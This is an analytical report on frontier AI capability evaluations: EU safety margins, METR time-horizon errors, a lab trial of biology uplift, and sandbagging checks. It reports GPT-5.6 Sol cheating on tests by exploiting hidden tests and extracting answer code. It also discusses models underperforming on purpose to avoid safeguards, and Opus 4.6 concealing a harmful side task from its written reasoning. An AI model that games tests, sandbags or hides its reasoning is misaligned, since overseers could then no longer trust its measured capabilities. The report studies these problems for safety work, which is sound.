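The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter turns some of these voluntary practices into commitments to a regulator. For each serious danger, a developer that signs it must define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The developer must then apply a "safety margin" when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

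The EU Code of Practice requires a safety margin that is appropriate to the risk and accounts for uncertainty about the source of the danger, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's example of the first is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, and its example of the second is under-elicitation. The safeguards are uncertain because someone may get around them or switch them off. The Code sets no figure for the margin, so a developer could satisfy the wording with either the 8 points or the 26 points from METR's 2024 experiment, but would have to defend its choice.

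Version 3.1 of Google's framework repeats part of this list almost word for word. Google DeepMind includes later improvements in capability and circumvention of safeguards among the factors that may affect how much risk remains after safeguards. It does not include under-elicitation there, and relies on its general promise of conservative tests.

The Code sets a higher standard for elicitation than "appropriate". Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers. Their effort must match what realistic attackers could do, and their tools and scaffolds must match those people are expected to use with the model. The safety margin covers whatever the testers still missed, so a developer that has fine-tuned its model for the worst case can defend a smaller margin.

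Before releasing a model, each developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that must include its reasons for accepting the risk, details of the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is very close to what Stein-Perlman asked for, but the report goes to a regulator. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only if that is needed to deal with the risk.

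The developer must update the report if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds. More training, a larger computing budget, new tools, a serious incident or better test methods could each provide such a reason. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The exception for unchanged models is a weak point because people may learn to get much more out of a model whose weights stay the same, and the developer would then have to notice this and update the report on its own initiative.

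### Who has to comply

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU. The Act presumes a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code is voluntary, and signing it is one way to show compliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to satisfy the regulator by other means.

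The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

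No fine under these powers appears to have become public by early October 2026, though the Commission may be acting privately, since it can start with confidential requests for information. Without a public decision, outsiders don't know how large a margin the AI Office will accept or how it will judge whether elicitation was good enough. In California, by contrast, Stelling and colleagues explain that a state law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its own published framework. A court would have very little to enforce if the framework used terms like "marginally earlier" and "appropriate".

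## METR's 2026 time horizons and errors in both directions

The EU Code's safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation and later gains in capability, both of which make a test score too low. Other faults make scores too high, and in 2026 METR found errors of both kinds in its best-known measurements.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It matters for capability thresholds because a model that can complete long technical tasks might be able to automate AI research. In 2025, METR cited a horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350) when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models. By mid-2026, the figures for the best models were too uncertain to support such a judgement on their own.

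### How METR fits a time horizon

The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. If it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

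chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR fits h and β to each model's results separately. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is h / 4^(1/β).

METR estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and its figures imply a slope of about 0.6. On this curve, the model has an 82 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

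A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is also an average across tasks. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers came to each task without background knowledge. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner, so the horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's work a model can do.

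### A correction that lowered the scores

In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Flattening the curve raises the time horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. In an invented example, a strong model completes 75 per cent of two-hour tasks, and the evaluators have few longer tasks. The curve must pass near that point, and its slope determines where it falls to 50 per cent. A slope of 0.7 gives a horizon of 9.6 hours, and a slope of 0.6 gives 12.5 hours. A weak model that completes 25 per cent of two-hour tasks reaches 50 per cent on shorter tasks, so the same flattening lowers its horizon from 25 minutes to 19. The mistake therefore overstated the horizons of the newest models,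 which are most likely to be near a threshold.

METR then looked for other errors. Most of the reasonable alternatives it tried also lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons, while several raised the 80 per cent horizons.

| Source of error | Change in 50% horizon after adjustment | Change in 80% horizon after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on steep slopes | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
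| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% (0 to 60% possible) | Up by perhaps 20% (0 to 50% possible) |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 10% either way, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |

The shape of the curve matters because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the standard curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better.

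Errors in task lengths inflate the longest horizons in particular. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all the recorded lengths contain random errors, the longest ones will tend to be overestimates.

The effect of the public tasks is harder to interpret. Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at the optimisation problems among them. Without the public tasks, and with an adjustment for errors in task lengths, METR's estimate for the model falls to 5 hours 20 minutes. That is less than half the published figure but just inside the original 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 66 hours.

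METR had also moved scores in both directions in January, when it added longer tasks, repaired or removed faulty ones and changed its testing software. METR (2026) raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. Because horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster.

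### Mythos Preview and the end of the scale

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. None of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that are too hard for that model. If a model passed three of the five longest tasks in a suite, for instance, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 15 to 95 per cent.

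The figure "at least 16 hours" marks the end of the range METR trusts. It is not a guaranteed minimum, because the statistical interval extends down to 8.5 hours. The upper end of the interval, 55 hours, is even less certain because it depends on extrapolating the curve well past the longest task. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to know the upper end, and cannot get it by adding a fixed margin to 16 hours.

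METR could get better limits from longer tasks, but these are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, assuming everyone finished.

The overall trend is visible despite the wide intervals. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

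### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In June it detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gave three estimates of the model's time horizon and considered none robust.

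| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in 5, failing honestly in 5 and cheating in 10. Its success rate is 25 per cent if the evaluators count cheating as failure, 50 per cent if they discard those attempts and 75 per cent if they count cheating as success. Because there are few other long tasks to constrain the curve, changes of this size can move the time horizon by days or weeks.

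Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes the score too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success makes the score too high if the model could not have. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success.

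The best way to score cheating depends on the risk being assessed. A model that copies the expected answer has produced no useful research, so METR's usual rule makes sense for a threshold about automating research. In a cyberattack, finding hidden files and exploiting weaknesses may be the skills that matter. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so evaluators could fix the exploited tasks, state the rules more clearly and run the tasks again.

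METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

Any mistake about those models would also affect this argument, and METR's scale could no longer measure the strongest of them precisely. But fully automating AI research is much harder than completing a self-contained task of a day or two, so METR did not need a precise horizon to reach its conclusion. Later evidence from real work supports that conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to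 four hours. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures are for October, when models newer than Sol were in use and people were still central to the work.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

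### Opposite errors in one coding test

A single benchmark can contain some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which the choice of scaffold had changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

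The faulty tests affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If they rejected every correct solution except the original repair, a model that had not memorised the repairs could score at most about 84 per cent, while one that had could score higher. An evaluator could not tell whether a score of 80 per cent came from a highly capable model held back by faulty tests or a weaker one that had memorised some repairs.

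Adding 16 points to every score would correct for the worst case of the faulty tests but make the memorisation problem worse. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. An evaluator who still needed a coding score would have to repair the tests and write new problems, as OpenAI later did for the V8 flaws that Astra had probably seen in training.

Automatic marking can also score models too highly, because code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR found in follow-up work that models performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

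### The arithmetic of age

If the time horizon of the best models doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *n* months old understates the current horizon by a factor of 2^(n/d). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. METR's own estimates of the doubling time vary with the period of data it fits.

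| Basis | Doubling time | Factor after 6 months | Factor after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Newsroom America | 4 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 |

METR calculated its figures before the March correction, which lowered the newest values and so probably made the recent trend a little less steep.

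The factor does not measure any change in the old model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with a measured horizon of 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the best available model would reach about 34 hours six months later, but Opus 4.6 would still have whatever ability it had in February. A margin for better scaffolds, which METR's 2024 experiment tried to estimate, is a separate correction. Someone asking what AI can do in August should multiply Opus 4.6's score by 2.8, but someone deciding whether to keep Opus 4.6 on sale should not.

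Any error in the old figure also carries over to the estimate for the frontier. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7.6 hours, METR's estimate after adjusting for errors in task lengths, the frontier in August would be about 22 hours instead of 34. The newest entry on METR's chart may not represent the frontier. METR says the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and its list of models without horizons has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

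### METR's autumn updates

METR's later work in 2026 relied less on a single time horizon. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not intend the work to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

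On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic based on an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes the doubling in Anthropic's research threshold, though the threshold also sets other conditions. If time horizons also began growing twice as fast, their doubling time would fall from four months to two, and a six-month-old figure would understate the frontier time horizon by a factor of eight.

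Outsiders can't check much of this result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it described as proprietary. The growth figure also comes from well-specified tests, where models tend to do better than in ordinary work.

Later that month, METR released a new time horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the accompanying post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

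Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first claim. Its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, eight months after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6.

The evidence on growth is less clear. From March to October, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve to those figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. In the same fit, the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which agrees with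 Naam, who relies on that measure. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

### Rules that only raise scores

A rule that always moves scores upward would treat all these faults as weak elicitation. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 50 per cent horizon of 30 hours, and its model scored 12 hours six months ago, with the same interval as Opus 4.6. Under this rule, the developer would multiply the score by 2.8 for age, get 34 hours and classify the model as above the threshold. But the model hasn't changed, so the age factor doesn't apply. Correcting for errors in task lengths lowers the score to 7.6 hours, and allowing for a scaffold that lengthens the horizon by half raises it to 11.4 hours.

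This estimate is well below the threshold, but the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed it. The original interval had an upper bound of 66 hours, and lowering it in the same proportion gives about 42 hours, even before the allowance for a better scaffold. The developer may therefore have good reason to classify the model as above the threshold because the interval is so wide, and more long tasks could narrow it. If the developer had relied on the age factor, it would have reached the same classification, but reversing it would have become harder every month.

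Correcting in both directions gives a developer more room to choose the answer it wants. Most of METR's adjustments lower the scores of the strongest models, so a developer hoping for a lower classification could adopt those adjustments and neglect elicitation. It could prevent this by committing to its corrections before it sees the results, or by letting an outside evaluator choose them.

A safety test score that is too high leads to more caution about the model tested, but it can be dangerous when a developer uses that model as a safe reference for another. Suppose an older model, already judged safe, scored 60 per cent on a test, but 10 of those points came from questions it had seen in training. A new model that has seen none of the questions scores 57 per cent. The new model appears weaker but is 7 points stronger, and adding the same margin to both scores would not correct their order.

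## A biology trial published after its models were superseded

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices in a laboratory is to test them there, but this takes so long that the models may be out of date before the results appear. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices do eight weeks of laboratory work and gave about half of them access to the best language models then available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, but the newest Anthropic model the volunteers could use in the first 34 of the trial's 39 sessions was Claude Opus 4.

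### The trial

Most of the volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked independently, without protocols, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus can't replicate by itself. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced each one.

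The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), and so did five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 volunteers. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 69 per cent succeeding with the models and 55 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded at cell culture with the models and 63 per cent without, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of volunteers who reached the step was higher in the language-model group.

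### What the null result allows

The trial gives no evidence that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it is only weak evidence that they did not help. Two more successes in the language-model group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, higher than the other group's. In Active Site's plain summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

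The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with only the internet is 6.6 per cent, the rate with language models could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 per cent.

The team had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them, but the observed rates were much lower. At those rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit.

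After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks to get more out of the data. The model accounts for differences between people and uses the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others.

| Estimate | Success with language models relative to without | 95% interval | Probability that the models help |
|---|---|---|---|
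| Observed, all three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | Not given |
| Statistical model, all three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 | 78% |
| Statistical model, a similar task outside the trial | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | 85.5% |

The claim that AI made novices about 1.4 times as successful comes from the last row. That figure is a prediction for new people attempting a typical task of this kind, with about a one-in-seven chance that the models make no difference or reduce success. It can't be multiplied across three tasks to give 1.42³, or about 2.9, because the direct estimate for all three is only 1.32. The same people probably tend to succeed at several tasks, and the language-model group did slightly worse on one of the core tasks.

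Hong and colleagues say the last interval probably rules out an effect larger than 2.6 times. That assumes the untested task resembles the five tested ones, and they did this analysis only after low success rates had weakened the planned one. But the observed result has a similar upper limit, so a very large effect seems unlikely for these models and users. A developer whose threshold was a fivefold increase in success could use the trial to argue that the mid-2025 models were below it, but the trial couldn't support that argument for a threshold of a doubling, because all three intervals include 2.

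### Why written tests gave a different answer

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also do much better on written questions with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high. The benefit did not extend to long-form virology, where the group without models scored 0.58 and the group with them scored 0.53.

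The difference may be partly because laboratory work requires skills that text conveys badly. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and novices may miss errors that an expert would catch.

The volunteers may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Yet on cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful. Because the volunteers were only briefly trained, the trial is a reasonable test of what an ordinary novice can achieve with a model, but a poor guide to what someone could achieve after months of learning to get the most from one. Hong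 and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

### What the trial is worth for a 2026 model

The trial's success rate with only the internet will stay useful longer than the results that depend on a particular AI model. Experts had disagreed about that rate for years. The internet-only condition is also close to the baselines in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, which are the tools available in 2023 and 2021, respectively. Researchers running later trials can use the rate to check whether their volunteers and tasks are similar to this trial's.

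The gap between written scores and laboratory results may also persist in newer models, though nobody knows whether it is as wide. If a 2026 model scores well on virology questions, the trial is a reason to doubt, but not to rule out, that the model would help novices as much as the score suggests.

The trial's estimate of how much language models help is its most outdated result. Even in 2025 it covered a changing mix of models, because volunteers could switch freely between models from three companies and had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions. The trial therefore can't show how much GPT-5 would have helped someone who had it from the start, let alone how much the models in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* would help, which are several releases newer than Opus 4. People have also had more practice with AI since then, and developers have built specialised biology tools. Most of these changes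 would increase the uplift, so a small effect in 2025 doesn't rule out a large one now. METR's doubling times can't correct the estimate, because they are based on the length of mostly software tasks.

The trial bears most directly on Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 decision about Claude Opus 4, which was among the models tested. It found no significant benefit in the laboratory, but the intervals are too wide to show that the benefit was negligible, and the volunteers were not trying as hard as a determined attacker might. Lowering the classification of Opus 4 would also have mattered much less by the time the result appeared, because Anthropic was selling a more capable model.

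### Who has used the result

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives the clearest record of people changing their minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of trial participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with language models. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent.

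Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. A small change seems right, since the question was about 2028 and the evidence was about 2025 models.

There is little public evidence that developers have relied on the trial to classify newer models, although their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund it. Anthropic may have come closest in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and mentioned an ambiguous laboratory study that sounds like this one. OpenAI has left room for such evidence in its precautionary biology rating for GPT-6 Astra.

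For newer models, developers have mostly relied on their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes questioning by experts and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, points out that the judgement depends on labour-intensive tests.

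The Active Site trial can't fill that gap, because those tests measure whether a model can replace or speed up experts. A trial of expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

### Repeating the trial

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it plans to repeat the study. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, proposes in a post for METR (2026) that researchers run such a trial about every six months. Developers would keep giving each new model written tests, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

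Righetti thinks people who can run such a trial are scarcer than the money to fund one. This trial took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. It cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written biology benchmark. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

Regular trials would still lag behind the models. If a trial finished its laboratory work every six months and publication took another six, as it did here, the newest published result would always be between six and twelve months old. Developers could shorten the delay by getting the results before publication. Righetti accepts the lag for models that their developers host, but not for irreversible releases, such as downloadable weights, or for cases where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

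A repeat of the same size might also miss the change that forecasters expect. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7 per cent of the language-model group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 per cent in 2030. A trial would need at least 500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 11 per cent with a one-sided test. With about 77 in each group, it would almost certainly detect a fivefold difference, such as 25 per cent against 5. In the survey, that result would have raised the median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A trial of this size is therefore best used to detect large effects. Measuring success on single tasks and smaller steps would reveal a modest effect sooner.

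### Old models in the wider literature

The Active Site trial went out of date even though it used leading models, added new ones as they came out, gave exact dates and had "mid-2025" in its title. Many papers do much worse. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

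By that measure, the trial's gap was probably close to zero while the volunteers were working, but it grew before publication. Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper was published, scores 11.72 points higher than Opus 4 on the same index, so the delay in publication added a gap about as large as the one the typical paper has because of its choice of model.

The audit's main figure depends heavily on when the tests took place. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a testing date (28 per cent in medicine and 5 per cent in coding). For the rest, they usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which happens to be the delay in the Active Site trial. If they had assumed no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and with a year's delay it would be 3.83. Papers that state a date have a smaller gap of 3.52 points, but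 that figure may not apply to the others, because papers that give dates may be more careful in general, including about which model they test.

Vague model names cause a similar problem. The audit counts 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of those 810 name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others give only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as a 2023 version.

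Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. They estimate that most papers could cover these in about two sentences. The test date matters just as much to someone deciding about a threshold, because without it they can't tell which newer models the study missed.

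Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a finding from an old model can still be true. They did not rerun any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions about AI had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. A 2026 model, too, might give novices little help in a laboratory. A developer that cites the Active Site trial in support of a newer model should therefore name the models and dates, state the interval along with the null result, and give its evidence that its own model would not help more.

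## Checks for models that underperform on purpose

Active Site's trial went out of date because developers released better models. Even a test of the newest model can be misleading if the model sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 and found no explicit case, but acknowledged that its check could easily miss a subtle one.

### Why an ordinary margin may be too small

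Weak elicitation tends to lower scores on many tests, so a developer can measure its effect on harmless tasks, as METR did in 2024, and use the result as a rough margin on other tests. But a sandbagging model might do its best on harmless tasks and underperform only where a high score would bring stronger safeguards. Clymer calls this "concentrated" underperformance.

In an invented example, better elicitation adds between 3 and 8 points on each of twenty harmless biology tests. The developer therefore adds 8 points to its model's score of 30 per cent on a weapons-related test, and the result of 38 is well below the threshold of 60. If the model could have scored 65, the 8-point margin covers less than a quarter of the 35-point gap, and running more harmless tests would not reveal the mistake.

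### The check on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of the final Opus 4.6 model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that the model had considered these. It also scored how unusual or worrying each transcript seemed. A researcher reviewed every case with a sandbagging score above zero or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10, and found no explicit sandbagging.

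Anthropic also looked for scores that fell during training, as they might if a model began to sandbag partway through. Of about 200 tasks with enough data, eight had scores that fell markedly from an earlier version of the model to a later one.

| Tasks with falling scores | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Nearly saturated and prone to cheating; even the worst version did well |
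| Three on weapons | Later versions refused; the helpful-only version did not, and scored highly |
| One on hacking | A quirk in short contexts that did not affect success in longer ones |
| Two on weapons, with few refusals | Not clearly understood; a brief look suggested harmless variation |

The last two are the most worrying, because a model trying to avoid safeguards would have a reason to do badly on them. However, Anthropic based its assessment on the best score from any version, so a lower score from a later version could not lower the result. It could only hide improvement since the earlier version.

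In a third check, Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that Anthropic associated with refusing or with being tested. This did not significantly change the model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions, though neither set was among the tests Anthropic's policy required.

Anthropic used the checks as supporting evidence when it decided that Opus 4.6 was below its next thresholds. It thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes saying so in their reasoning, but conceded that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected by an assessment like this". It later repeated the transcript check on Claude Mythos Preview. *Sandbagging*, a third-party summary, records that 597 of those 1,000 transcripts came from a helpful-only version doing biology tasks.

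### What 1,000 transcripts can miss

With no cases of sandbagging found in 1,000 transcripts, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true rate extends to about 0.37 per cent. That limit covers only sandbagging the grader would detect, and a low overall rate can still hide a problem with one important test. Suppose there are 200 tests with equal numbers of transcripts, and the model always sandbags on one of them. About five transcripts in the sample would come from that test. If only a tenth of such transcripts contain visible evidence of sandbagging, the sample has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one that does. A developer could raise that chance by sampling more transcripts from the tests that matter most to its decision.

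Newer models may also reveal less in their written reasoning. In another test, Anthropic told Claude models to complete a harmful side task without looking suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26 per cent. The models were following instructions, so the result does not show that Opus 4.6 would choose to sandbag. But it weakens the assumption that a model that was sandbagging would reveal it in its reasoning.

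Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the best defence is to compare dangerous-capability scores with scores on related harmless tasks. If a model is excellent at ordinary virology but poor at the dangerous parts, testers should ask why. Clymer adds in his post for Redwood Research that a model that underperforms on purpose on only a few tasks produces an odd pattern of scores, but doing so on many tasks gives developers more chances to train the behaviour out. The comparison is less useful for skills that are hard to predict from others, such as fooling tools that read the model's internal activity.

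### Whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities

Researchers can't easily test a method of finding hidden abilities on an ordinary model, because they don't know what hidden abilities it has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

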